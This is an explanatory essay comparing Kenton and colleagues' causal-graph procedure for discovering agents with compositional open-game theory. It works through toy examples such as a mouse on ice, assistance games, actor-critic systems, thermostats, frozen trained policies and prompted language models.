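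Merging players who always get the same reward can remove equilibria but cannot add any. The merged player can make every change that one of the original players could have made alone, and can also make several at once.

The equilibrium that disappears was not very plausible, because it requires Cleo to plan a move that would earn her 0 when she could have 8. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out and gives the same play in both trees. Bob would go left and Cleo would go right, so Ann goes right. The two trees would agree in any finite game where players see all earlier moves. Kenton and colleagues assume subgame-perfect play, so an experimenter who only watched the game could not tell whether Ann or Cleo makes the last move.

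The experimenter can find out by changing the rewards, but the result depends on how the causal graph represents them. Suppose the graph has one variable for the reward that Ann and Cleo share and another for Bob's. Terminal edges then run from the shared reward's mechanism to both Ann's and Cleo's rules, so Algorithm 2 treats Ann and Cleo as one agent.

If Ann's reward and Cleo's are separate variables, an experiment can show whether Cleo makes the second move for her own reward or Ann makes it for the sum of the two. The experimenter leaves Cleo's reward alone and changes Ann's, so that after Ann goes right, Ann gets 20 if the next move is left and 0 if it is right. If Cleo makes that move, she still goes right and gets 8. If Ann makes it, she now goes left, because the two rewards add up to 20 for left and 8 for right.

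| Actual players | Verdict with one shared reward variable | Verdict with two reward variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cleo | Two agents (wrong) | Three agents (right) |
| Ann and Bob | Two agents (right) | Two agents (right) |

A modeller cannot always draw two variables, however, because an experimenter must be able to change each one separately. If Ann and Cleo have separate bank accounts, an experimenter can pay Ann without paying Cleo, but if they both care about the size of a single harvest, there is only one quantity to change.

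Leaving utilities out of the graph can even cause opposing agents to be treated as one. Suppose the graph for the two agents from earlier, who disagree about how many bicycles there should be, contains their decisions and the number of bicycles but no utilities. Both agents respond to changes in how that number depends on their decisions, so the number of bicycles gets a terminal edge to each decision rule, and Algorithm 2 gives both agents the same colour.

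### The assistance game

A shared reward is the defining feature of an *assistance game*, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the version that Kenton and colleagues examine, a human and a robot each make two decisions. Only the human knows the human's preferences, but the robot can observe the human's decisions. All four decisions affect a single utility that the human and the robot share.

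Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 gives the right mechanised causal graph for this system. Algorithm 2 then gives all four decisions the same colour, so the resulting game graph has one agent where there should be two. The game breaks Assumption 1, which requires each connected group of decisions and utilities to belong to one agent.

This mistake can matter more than the one about Ann and Cleo, because the robot lacks information that the human has. In a much smaller assistance game, a person wants tea or coffee with equal probability and presses one of two buttons. The robot sees the press and brings a drink, and both score 1 if it is the one the person wanted. A single agent who chose both the button and the drink would use a code, such as left for tea and right for coffee, and would always score 1.

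Two separate agents might not provide the perfect service that a designer would predict from the merged graph. Suppose the person always presses the left button and the robot always brings tea. They score ½ on average, but neither can do better by changing alone. The person gains nothing from pressing a different button while the robot ignores it, and the robot gains nothing from responding to the button while the person always presses the same one. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this outcome, because the robot never learns which drink the person wants, so no part of the game can be analysed on its own.

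Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible fix using *sufficient recall*, a condition that an agent meets when the arrows between its decision rules form no loop. In the drinks example, the person's best way to press the buttons depends on how the robot responds, and the robot's best response depends on how the person presses them. If the algorithm treated the person and robot as one agent, that agent's decision rules would form a loop, which the algorithm could use as evidence that there are really two agents.

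The same check would not separate Ann from Cleo. Ann's best move depends on what Cleo would do, but Cleo sees Ann's move, so Cleo's best response doesn't depend on Ann's rule. Because there is no loop, the two would keep the same colour. This error would not change the prediction, at least with subgame-perfect play. The check could also wrongly divide one person into two agents, because someone who writes a coded note and later forgets the code is in the same position as the person and the robot.

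In an open game, a modeller who wants to keep a human and a robot separate doesn't regroup them. Both can receive the same reward and still be different players. This gives the right number of agents here, but only because the modeller already knew how many there were.

### An agent that the causal test misses

Kenton and colleagues give another example that breaks Assumption 1, and this time an agent disappears. One agent's decision affects only the other agent's utility, so no path leads from that decision to the first agent's own utility.

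A version with the mouse shows how this can happen. Every night, a householder leaves cheese in the cellar or the kitchen. The mouse goes to one of the rooms without knowing where the cheese is that night, and scores 1 if it finds the cheese. The householder, who does not care what happens to the cheese, scores 1 if the mouse goes to the cellar. Over many nights, the mouse learns where the cheese usually is, so a householder who understands this will always leave the cheese in the cellar.

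Algorithm 1 holds the mouse's rule fixed when it tests the householder's rule. If the mouse always goes to the cellar, the householder scores 1 wherever the cheese is, and if it always goes to the kitchen, the householder scores 0. The householder never has a reason to prefer one room, so under the theory's assumptions no change to the payoffs produces a response. Algorithm 2 then labels both the placing of the cheese and the householder's utility as chance. It finds only one agent, the mouse, even though the householder is using the cheese to control the mouse.

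In such cases, Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised causal graph accurate and the game graph wrong. The mechanised graph still contains a path from the householder's rule to the mouse's rule, then to the mouse's move and the householder's utility, but the assumptions about best responses and tie-breaking stop an agent from using that path. Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents learn to benefit from their own rule's effect on others, and how to extend Algorithm 2 to find them.

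An open-game modeller would include the householder as a player from the start, but the usual calculation doesn't explain the householder's behaviour either. Composition also holds the mouse's strategy fixed, so the householder's continuation gives both rooms the same value, and either room is a best response. Having the cheese and the mouse in the cellar is an equilibrium, and so is having both in the kitchen.

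Both frameworks do better if the mouse can smell the cheese before it moves. If the mouse's rule is to follow the smell, the householder's continuation is 1 for the cellar and 0 for the kitchen. The causal graph gains an arrow from the cheese to the mouse's move. This completes a path from the cheese to the householder's utility, so Algorithm 1 can now detect the householder's response. But this is a different system, because the mouse reacts to tonight's cheese instead of the householder's habits.

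### When several components make one agent

The actor-critic system raises a different difficulty, because one can reasonably describe it as either one agent or two. In this example, the mouse's brain consists of a critic, which predicts the payoff of each move, and an actor, which takes the move with the higher prediction. With the ice and cheese as before, an accurate critic predicts 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, so the actor goes right.

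In the detailed graph, the actor's score is the predicted payoff and the critic's score is accuracy. Terminal edges connect each component's rule only to its own score, so Kenton and colleagues count two agents.

A coarser graph keeps only the move, the mouse's position and the payoff, leaving out the predictions and both scores. An experimenter who moves the cheese no longer holds the critic fixed, because the critic is not in the graph. The critic learns new predictions, the actor changes direction, and the experimenter sees a single decision rule respond to the cheese. The result is the original graph of the mouse, with one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both the detailed and the coarse graph as accurate descriptions of the same system.

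An experiment can show that Christiano's drawing, in which the critic is the only agent, is wrong. The drawing includes the critic's predictions but treats the actor's move as chance. If an experimenter reversed the actor's score, so that lower predictions scored higher, the actor would learn to take the move with the lowest prediction. Because the actor's rule adapts to how its moves are scored, the drawing should show its move as a decision.

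Correcting the diagram does not by itself reveal the hidden incentive to control position and payoff, because the standard analysis covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say a suitable analysis for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. The coarse graph avoids this problem.

However, the coarse graph depends on a condition that it does not show. Suppose the cheese moves, so that going right is worth 0.30 and going left 0.70. The critic correctly predicts 0.30 for going right but wrongly predicts 0.10 for going left, so the actor keeps going right. The critic is scored only on its prediction for the move taken, so its error about going left does not affect its score. Correcting that error would make the actor go left but would not improve the critic's score, because the expected squared error of an accurate prediction is 0.21 on either side.

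Neither part can gain by changing alone, yet the mouse as a whole goes the wrong way. A learning program can avoid this by sometimes trying moves it currently rates as worse. The single-agent description is therefore accurate only if the system explores enough for the critic to make good predictions about both moves.

In an open game, a modeller could regroup the actor and critic as one player, but would then have to decide what this player wants. If it maximises the sum of the two scores, it gains by overestimating the payoff. Raising the prediction for the chosen move to 0.5 above its true value adds 0.5 to the actor's score and takes only 0.25 from the critic's. In the original example, the combined player would still go right, but it would predict a payoff of 1.20 when the highest possible payoff is 1. To get the intended agent, the modeller has to replace both scores with the actual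 payoff. Giving both scores the same colour in a causal graph would cause the same problem, since an agent's utility there is the sum of its utility variables.

### A group that maximises nothing

Each player in the prisoner's dilemma maximises their own payoff, but the pair doesn't maximise its total payoff, or any other measure that increases when both players do better. They both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each.

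Ghani and colleagues use this example to explain why they define open games so generally. If every component had to maximise something, joining two valid components could produce an invalid one, so they require only that each component have a best-response relation. Placing the two prisoners side by side produces another open game, with a pair of moves going out and a pair of payoffs coming in. A modeller can use this game inside a larger model without treating the pair as having a common goal.

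If the prisoners do form a coalition, the modeller can represent this in two steps. First, the modeller regroups the game so that one player controls both moves. That player's reward is still a pair of numbers, and a maximiser cannot choose between (2, 2) and (3, 0) without some way to rank them. The modeller then adds the two payoffs, as Capucci and colleagues suggest for players who share profits. Here too, the selection function has to come last, after the payoffs are added. Cooperation yields a total of 4, against 3 if one player defects and 2 if both do, so the coalition cooperates.

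A causal graph can count the two prisoners as one agent if the modeller draws their moves as one variable and their payoffs as another. Suppose an experimenter fines each player 2 for defecting. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, 2 against 1 if the other player cooperates and 0 against −1 if the other defects, so both switch to cooperation. The joint rule has responded to a change in payoffs. It would not respond if the moves had no effect on the payoffs, since neither player would then have a reason to change.

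Algorithm 2 therefore labels the joint move as a decision and the payoffs as its utility. The pair counts as an agent because it adapts, though it does not choose what is best for the pair. Someone who assumed from this label that the pair maximised its total payoff would predict cooperation even without the fine. Kenton and colleagues' theorem doesn't support this conclusion, because it assumes that agents optimise. Under the definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use, the pair would not be an agent for the total payoff, because an agent must respond rationally to its utility.

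Open games with different numbers of players can also be equal. Ghani and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs built in, to a game in which one player chooses among four options worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both games have four strategy profiles, and in both, one profile is the best response to all four. If mutual defection corresponds to the option worth 4, the theory treats the games as equal.

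This happens because once the modeller puts the payoffs inside the game, none are left to vary. Before that, one could tell two prisoners from a coalition by trying different payoffs and seeing which moves are best responses. The causal test relies on the same kind of variation. Ghani and colleagues describe the equality as a technical consequence of their definition and say a more elaborate mathematical structure avoids it.

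### Which variables to include

The actor-critic graphs have different numbers of agents because they include different variables. The choice of variables also affects which ones count as decisions and utilities. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what thermometer a factory builds, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct.

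| Variables in the graph | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people start measuring temperature on a different scale, the designer will draw a different blueprint, and the factory will build a different thermometer. The experimenter sees the blueprint's mechanism respond if the graph includes the blueprint, but otherwise the thermometer's mechanism appears to respond.

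These findings are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means something different in each graph. In the graph with the blueprint, the mechanism is the process that turns a blueprint into a thermometer, and a new temperature scale does not affect that process. In the graph without the blueprint, the mechanism covers everything that determines which thermometer gets built, including the designer's choice. Kenton and colleagues consider each set of labels reasonable for its purpose.

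The mouse's move can be merged into its position in the same way, leaving a graph with only position and payoff. The mouse ends up on the right in 75% of episodes when the cheese is usually there, and in 25% when the cheese is usually on the left. Because the distribution of positions changes with the cheese's usual location, Algorithm 2 labels position as the decision, and the slipping becomes part of how that decision comes about.

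Algorithm 2 can miss the mouse if the variables are poorly chosen. Suppose the graph contains only the mouse's position and its footprints. The mouse would go to the same place whether an experimenter covered the floor with flour or swept it clean. No arrow would therefore run between the mechanisms, and the algorithm would find no agent.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point from causal graphs to agency in general. They start from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary between it and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle. A *reference frame* is a full set of such choices.

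An agent's boundary can be drawn in different places. For example, if a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations, one could count the whole network and its random-number generator as part of the agent, or only the last few layers. The choice matters because quantities such as the agent's optimal policy can depend on it.

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a reward that is always zero is consistent with everything a system might do. To pick out meaningful goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether a system is adaptive similarly depends on what the observer counts as adaptation. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to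 change.

Abel and colleagues take their argument about the source of action from Kenton and colleagues, who had already said that their labels are relative to a choice of variables. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one plausible set of variables can reveal an agent while another rules it out. All three thermometer graphs contain a decision and a utility, so they don't support this claim. The footprints example is closer to supporting it, but its graph only fails to reveal the mouse, without ruling it out. Adding the cheese reveals the agent, which is a good reason to prefer the larger graph.

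The choice of frame therefore seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues suggest. Someone who draws two reward variables for Ann and Cleo must be able to change one without the other, and whether they can is a fact about the world. The three thermometer modellers also agree about what would happen if the temperature scale changed, though they give different names to what responds. The definition of a mechanism also settles part of the question about adaptation, because Kenton and colleagues count only changes in the decision rule.

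Abel and colleagues present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. An open-game modeller has less reason to object to their case, because building an open game already involves choosing where the ports go, who the players are and what each player prefers.

They also leave open how to choose a good frame. One option, which they trace to Dennett, is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does. By that standard, the best frame for the mouse with an actor and a critic depends on the question. The single-agent graph is sufficient to predict where a mouse that explores enough will go after the cheese moves. But only the detailed graph shows that the mouse will keep going right if someone stops the critic from learning and then moves the cheese.

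## What does each framework say about rocks, thermostats and trained policies?

When somebody stops the mouse's critic from learning, the mouse keeps doing what used to work. Thermostats, reflexes and most trained programs also behave in ways that suit the world they were shaped in, and they don't adapt when that world changes. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends largely on whether the modeller includes whatever shaped its behaviour.

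### Accidental fits

Kenton and colleagues begin with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other size would reduce the flow of water more. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and water would run past it, so the rock is not an agent.

Definitions based only on a system's behaviour have more trouble excluding the rock. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed a test based on compression. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if stating an objective makes the description of its behaviour shorter. Suppose a rock can have any of a million sizes. Specifying one of them takes about 20 bits, but the objective could take fewer in a language with a short code for "whatever size lets the least water through", in which case the rock would pass the test by accident.

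The test also fails for very simple agents. The mouse has two possible moves, so one bit describes its choice, and specifying an objective can't make that description shorter. Testing for adaptation avoids both problems, because even a one-bit policy can change when the cheese moves.

The criticism about accidents seems the weaker of the two. A fit to one part in a million rarely happens by chance, so a highly compressible system has probably gone through selection. But we cannot tell from compression what process selected the system, or whether that process would select differently in another world.

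Selection need not involve an agent either. Suppose a stream carries rocks into the pipe until one gets stuck. A wider pipe would have caught a larger rock, so the stream and the rock together respond to the pipe's width. An experimenter could test whether they respond because of the effect on the water by adding a second pipe that keeps the total flow constant. Wider pipes would still catch larger rocks, so the response fails the second condition for a terminal edge. With the second pipe in place, a plumber who chose rocks to stop the flow would have no reason to pick a larger one for a wider pipe.

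### Thermostats and their designers

A thermostat seems more like an agent than a rock does, because it reacts to the temperature. In cybernetics, an agent is something whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, and on a loose reading that includes thermostats. Kenton and colleagues also require the rule that produces the reactions to change.

One example is a heater that somebody alters so that it cools the room. In a toy version, switching the heater on warms the room and switching it off lets the room cool. The thermostat reads "too cold" or "too hot", each half the time, and the room becomes comfortable if its temperature then moves in the right direction. An experimenter then swaps the effects of on and off.

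| Thermostat's rule | Chance of comfort before the swap | Chance of comfort after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| On when too cold, off when too hot | 1 | 0 |
| Off when too cold, on when too hot | 0 | 1 |
| Always on | ½ | ½ |
| Always off | ½ | ½ |

An existing thermostat still follows the first rule after the swap, so the room stays uncomfortable. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the swap, they would probably have built a thermostat that followed the second rule, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

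The designers would also respond to a change in what the occupants find comfortable. But if the heater were disconnected, all four rules would do equally well, so the designers would have no reason to prefer a different one. This pattern marks a terminal edge.

### Trained policies

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a program to play the mouse's game. With the original ice and cheese, the program learns to go right, and the developers then freeze its policy. If the cheese moves so that *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the frozen program still goes right, and its chance of success falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If the developers retrain it after this change, it learns to go left and succeeds with probability 0.70. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

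A step-by-step graph of a bandit algorithm shows where the difference comes from. In *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, Ånestrand (2024) draws this graph with arrows to each policy from the previous policy, action and reward. Freezing the policy removes the arrows from the action and the reward, so each policy is a copy of the one before. If the cheese moves after that point, no path leads from the change to the policy.

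When Kenton and colleagues merge the steps into a single mechanised causal graph, intervening on the merged reward mechanism changes the reward at every step, including during training. Testing the frozen policy requires changing the reward only after training, so the two verdicts are about the same program under different interventions.

Some training processes would not respond to the change even if it happened before training. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* includes *offline* methods, which learn from recorded experience: the environment supplies examples from a dataset, whatever action the learner takes. If the developers recorded their data before the cheese moved, repeating the training would produce the same policy. The creation process would count as an agent only if it included collecting the data.

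A frozen policy can be harmful even if it does not count as an agent. In the world it was trained for, the frozen program gets the cheese as often as a program that is still learning. Kenton and colleagues say that for detecting goal-directed behaviour, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

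Dennett's *intentional stance* is a less strict test, under which a system is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as trying to achieve some objective. Ånestrand describes it as the most abstract of Dennett's three ways of predicting a system, the other two being to treat the system as a designed object or as physical matter. The intentional stance is not useful for a rock, which has no beliefs or desires. For the frozen program, "it wants cheese" is a good prediction until the cheese moves, and a bad one afterwards. Kenton and colleagues say one can read their definition as an alternative to the intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. The two can classify the frozen program differently, since someone who never expects the cheese to move has good reason to treat the program as an agent.

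### Fixing the strategy of an open game

In Ghani and colleagues' theory, an open game has one lens for each strategy profile, so the mouse's decision contains two. One sends out "right", the other "left", and both discard the payoff that comes back. Fixing the strategy leaves only one lens and therefore no choice.

To turn that lens into a zero-player component, the modeller also has to drop the mouse's preference. Suppose the modeller deletes "left" but still requires the mouse's move to be the better of "left" and "right". Once the cheese moves, "right" is no longer a best response, so the game has no equilibrium even though "right" is the mouse's only move. A zero-player component cannot fail this way. In an open game with agency, the modeller can instead fix the strategy first and then attach argmax, which always selects the only option available. The frozen mouse is then still a player,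 but only a dummy.

A rock is a constant function, and a thermostat is a function from readings to "on" or "off". Both are therefore zero-player components, even though the thermostat responds to temperature. If the modeller includes the designers, the thermostat becomes a decision with four strategies, one for each rule in the table. Swapping the heater's effects changes the continuation, so the best response changes from the first rule to the second.

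Capucci and colleagues call neural networks in training *open learners*, with the optimiser as their controller. If a modeller disconnects the optimiser and fixes the parameters, the network becomes an ordinary process that turns inputs into predictions.

One controller can also set the parameters of several copies. In the generative adversarial network that Capucci and colleagues describe, the discriminator appears twice in the diagram, once to score generated images and once to score real ones. The modeller sends the same parameters to both copies and adds up the changes that come back, which makes the two copies a single player. By the same reasoning, one design team sets the parameters of a thousand identical thermostats, and one training process sets those of a thousand copies of a frozen model.

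Both frameworks associate agency with whatever sets the policy. They can still disagree about a particular system, because a diagram can include a controller that has no effect. Gradient descent with a step size of zero, for example, never changes the parameters. The diagram still shows an optimiser connected to the network, but no change to the world would alter the policy, so the system would contain no agent by the causal test.

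### Reflexes, ants and proper agents

Including the creation process has some odd consequences. In a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex comes from a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He thought the same of the ant. Another reader objected that most people think of an agent as a physical object. A thermostat with its creation process is a strange object, since it includes engineers and work they may have finished years ago.

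Everitt suggested distinguishing *proper agents*, which are agentic in themselves, from systems that only inherit their agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while ants probably don't quite qualify. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed.

Some distinction of this kind seems necessary, or we could trace the credit for agency back indefinitely. Evolution produced the engineers who designed the thermostat, so one could credit the thermostat to evolution too. But engineers who learn that a heater now cools the room can redesign the thermostat within their own lifetimes. On Everitt's view, they are proper agents, and there is no need to look further back.

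There seems to be no formal definition of a proper agent yet. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It uses Dennett's distinction between Darwinian agents, which adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents, which adapt by experience, Popperian agents, which adapt by planning, and Gregorian agents, which learn from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a human who notices the cold puts on a coat.

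MacDermott and colleagues suggest making mechanism interventions on different timescales to measure how quickly a system adapts, and comparing its performance with and without the intervention to measure how effectively it adapts. By the second measure, moving the cheese lowers the frozen program's performance by 0.40, while a program that keeps learning eventually does as well as it would have without the move. MacDermott and colleagues rank a thermostat below a fish, and a fish below a human, rather than simply calling the thermostat a non-agent.

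The closest formal work is probably Ånestrand's thesis, which Everitt co-supervised. Ånestrand starts from a step-by-step model of a learning process and derives a *temporally abstracted model*, which describes the system after learning has converged. Under certain conditions, one can interpret it as a model of goal-directed behaviour. This explains how a process made of non-agentic parts can come to look like an agent, but it doesn't test whether a system adapts by itself.

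The step-by-step graph suggests how such a test could work. An experimenter would choose a moment and draw a boundary around the system, then change a mechanism after that moment while preventing anything outside the boundary from modifying the system. A proper agent would still change its policy. The frozen program and the thermostat would fail the test, but a program that was still learning would pass.

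### Fixed weights and changing input

Language models are harder to classify because their weights can stay fixed during use, yet their behaviour may change when the input describes a new situation. MacDermott and colleagues think that language models are probably Gregorian agents, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, and mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. It would be odd to let humans pass the test this way but not language models, even though these models would seem not to be agents if treated as frozen policies.

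Suppose a model with fixed weights plays the mouse's game after reading a message that states how slippery the ice is (*p*) and where the cheese usually is (*q*). The model goes right when *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9. If the experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1 and updates the message, the model goes left. Its move is *f*(*w*, *m*, *o*), where *w* is the weights, *m* is the message and *o* is anything the model observes about the current episode. Whether the model counts as an agent depends on which of these the modeller includes in the decision rule.

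| How the modeller treats the message | Decision rule | What happens to the rule when the cheese moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an observation | *f*(*w*, ·, ·), a function of *m* and *o* | It stays the same | Not an agent |
| As part of the mechanism | *f*(*w*, *m*, ·), a function of *o* alone | It changes from "go right" to "go left" | An agent, if the arrow is terminal |

If the message is an observation, it has its own node in the graph, with an arrow to the model's move. Algorithm 1 holds this node fixed while it varies *q*, so a model told that the cheese is usually on the right goes right wherever the cheese is. Like a thermostat, the model follows one rule and gets different readings.

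If the message is part of the mechanism, it has no node, and sending it is how the experimenter makes the model aware of the intervention. Kenton and colleagues treat the mouse in much the same way, since it learns about the cheese from earlier episodes that the graph leaves out. If the model's input contained a transcript of earlier games, the modeller would have to include the transcript in the mechanism too, and only facts about the current episode would remain as observations.

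The modeller has to choose one treatment or the other, because if the message has its own node but also changes the decision rule, an arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism and Algorithm 1 stops with an error. One critic of the paper considered this a dangerous simplification, because humans and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event.

Even if the message is part of the mechanism, the model still has to pass the test for a terminal edge. The experimenter tells the model that it will end up on the right whatever it does, then varies the cheese's stated location. The model has no reason to change its move. A crude program that always goes toward the stated location would still change its move and fail the test.

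However, treating messages as part of the mechanism may count too many systems as agents. Suppose a thermostat has a switch marked "heater" and "cooler" that selects between two built-in rules. If flipping the switch counts as informing the thermostat, its rule also changes when the heater is replaced with a cooler. The engineers worked out both rules in advance, and training could likewise have prepared the language model for both messages. It would be a better test to tell the model about an effect that never came up in training, such as a floor that reverses the mouse's direction on alternate days. MacDermott and colleagues measure a system's *robustness* by the range of environmental changes to which it adapts appropriately, and a thermostat with one switch would score very low.

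In an open game, the modeller has to decide which port the message enters. If it enters at the side with the other observations, the fixed model is a function and there is no player. If it enters at the top, where a controller sets the parameters, whoever writes the message is the controller. To make the model a player, the modeller has to replace it with a decision, which responds to the actual payoffs, whereas the model responds only to the message. If the message wrongly says that the cheese is usually on the left, the model goes left even though the decision would go right.

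## Can either framework find an agent that nobody has labelled?

As long as the message about the cheese is accurate, a language model that follows the message makes the same moves as a decision that responds to the actual payoffs, so someone who only watched them play could not tell them apart. Anyone looking for agents in an unfamiliar system has this difficulty, because the system has no squares marking its decisions and no list of its players.

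### What one behaviour leaves open

Suppose an observer watches a small box on the ice. The cheese is usually on the right, and the box goes right in every episode. At least three open games fit this behaviour. The first is a function that always outputs "right" and contains no player. The second is a decision that maximises its payoff, in a game where the payoff is 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left. The third is a player like the stubborn mouse, whose selection function always returns "right".

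| Component | Move when *q* = 0.9 | Move when *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function that outputs "right" | right | right |
| Maximiser | right | left |
| Player with a constant selection function | right | right |

Moving the cheese separates the maximiser from the other two, but no change to the payoffs will separate those two from each other.

Boxes that react to what they observe are just as ambiguous. Let *f* be any function from observations to moves. A maximiser who earns 1 for making the move *f*(*x*) after observing *x*, and 0 for any other move, will follow *f*. So the thermostat's behaviour fits a player who only wants to follow the thermostat's rule. The constant version needs a small change, because a selection function receives the continuation but not the observation. The modeller can specify that *f* is the best response in every context. Ghani and colleagues put no conditions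 on best-response functions, so this is also a valid open game.

Seeing how a box behaves in one context is weak evidence of which rule it follows. Suppose the box has two moves, each with a payoff of 0, ½ or 1. There are then nine possible continuations, and 2⁹ = 512 rules that pick one move for each. Seeing the box go right in one continuation eliminates half of these rules, leaving 256. The observer has to see the box in all nine continuations to identify the rule.

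*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) draws a distinction that helps in choosing which contexts to try. It calls a goal *context-independent* if the outcomes an agent finds acceptable depend only on which outcomes are possible, and not on which move leads to which. Moving the cheese from *q* = 0.9 to *q* = 0.1 tests for this because it swaps which move earns 0.70 and which earns 0.30, without changing the possible payoffs. The maximiser changes direction and still gets 0.70. The player with a constant selection function keeps going right and now gets 0.30, so its goal is context-dependent by this definition, even though the player ignores its context.

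Outcomes alone give even less information than moves do. If both moves yield 0.50, a mouse that accepts only "right" and a mouse that accepts either move find the same outcome acceptable. Hedges and colleagues show that converting a selection function into a list of acceptable outcomes and then back into moves can add moves but never remove any.

The theory does not explain how to run such tests on a real component. Hedges and colleagues imagine placing an agent in any situation and observing its choices, but they assume from the start that they have an agent. An observer who doesn't have one would need to work out where the component begins and ends, disconnect it from its surroundings and attach it to different payoffs. Open games provide a notation for the result of each step, but no procedure for carrying out the steps.

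### A language for building games

A compositional game theorist can fairly reply that nobody proposed the theory as a way to detect agents. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015) present selection functions as a language in which many models of choice become instances of one abstraction. They say they do not aim to settle which model suits a particular phenomenon. They also complain that economists often rework a decision problem until the agent appears to maximise something, even when a description of the decision process makes clear that the agent is not maximising anything.

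Imagine a diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine. An economist could invent a utility function that peaks at that bottle, and it would fit every order the diner has placed from this menu. If the restaurant adds a wine cheaper than all the others, the diner will switch to the bottle that used to be the cheapest. The selection function "second-cheapest" predicts this switch, but the invented utility function does not. A modeller who has seen only the old menu would need some other reason to choose the selection function, such as having asked the diner.

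Open games are also meant to let people use a component without looking inside it. Hedges and colleagues compare this to replacing one sorting method with another, which doesn't affect code that needs only a sorted list. But somebody searching for agents needs to look inside, because the difference between a player and a function may lie entirely in the hidden details.

Compositional game theory can still help with the search for an unlabelled agent. A modeller who suspects that a component is a maximiser can model that hypothesis and its alternatives as separate open games, then calculate which payoffs would make their behaviour differ. The candidate component and the experiment have to come from outside the theory.

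### What the causal procedure has to be given

Kenton and colleagues presented their procedure as a way to discover agents, so it should be held to a higher standard. The abstract of their 2022 paper describes an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes the more careful claim that the algorithm discovers "the presence of agents", "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

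Algorithm 1 needs a list of variables, already sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms, and a way to measure and set each one, so a video of the mouse would not be enough. Kenton and colleagues give some advice on choosing the variables, such as making sure that no value of one rules out a value of another. "The mouse is in the left square" and "the mouse is in the right square" therefore can't be two variables, because no experimenter could set both to "yes". A single variable for the mouse's position avoids the problem.

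Even specialists can sort the variables in a confusing way. In an earlier diagram of the program whose actions a human may override, Langlois and Everitt drew the program's policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from the human's modification. A reader could think the program sees, before it acts, whether the human has overridden it. Kenton and colleagues moved the policy to the mechanism layer, where the corresponding arrow means only that the policy adapts to the way overriding works.

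Experimenters also have to make sure that any agent can respond to their interventions. A market report may be enough for a firm, whereas a species would need many generations. Experimenters therefore have to guess what the agent might be and how it learns before choosing a method, and a wrong guess would make them miss the agent.

### Where do the mechanisms come from?

Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on incentive analysis, raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum post. He agreed that the definition works well on a diagram already divided into two layers. But to apply it to a physical system, one must know what counts as a policy and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of the system's influence on the world. He argued that the policy must be shaped by a representation of that influence because an action cannot cause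 itself.

Carey's examples were the spinal reflex and the fighting ant. If the ant fights because it somehow represents a threat to its queen, how accurately must it represent the coming battle for that to count? Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He concluded that there is no full procedure for identifying agents, and that the clear definition mostly shows how hard they are to identify.

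Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but pointed out that the repeated-game construction from the bandit example needs only the object-level variables of each round.

This works well for systems that operate in obvious rounds, such as a program that recommends one item at a time. In other cases, the modeller has to choose how long a round is, and that choice can change the verdict. For example, a mouse might repeat yesterday's move if it found cheese and otherwise switch. With the original ice and cheese, going right fails on 30% of days and going left fails on 70%, so in the long run the mouse goes right on 70% of days. After the cheese moves to *q* = 0.1, it goes right on only 30% of days. If its move stops affecting where it ends up, it goes right half the time wherever the cheese usually is, as long as it sometimes misses the cheese. So with one-day rounds, the mouse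 behaves the way the test requires an agent to behave.

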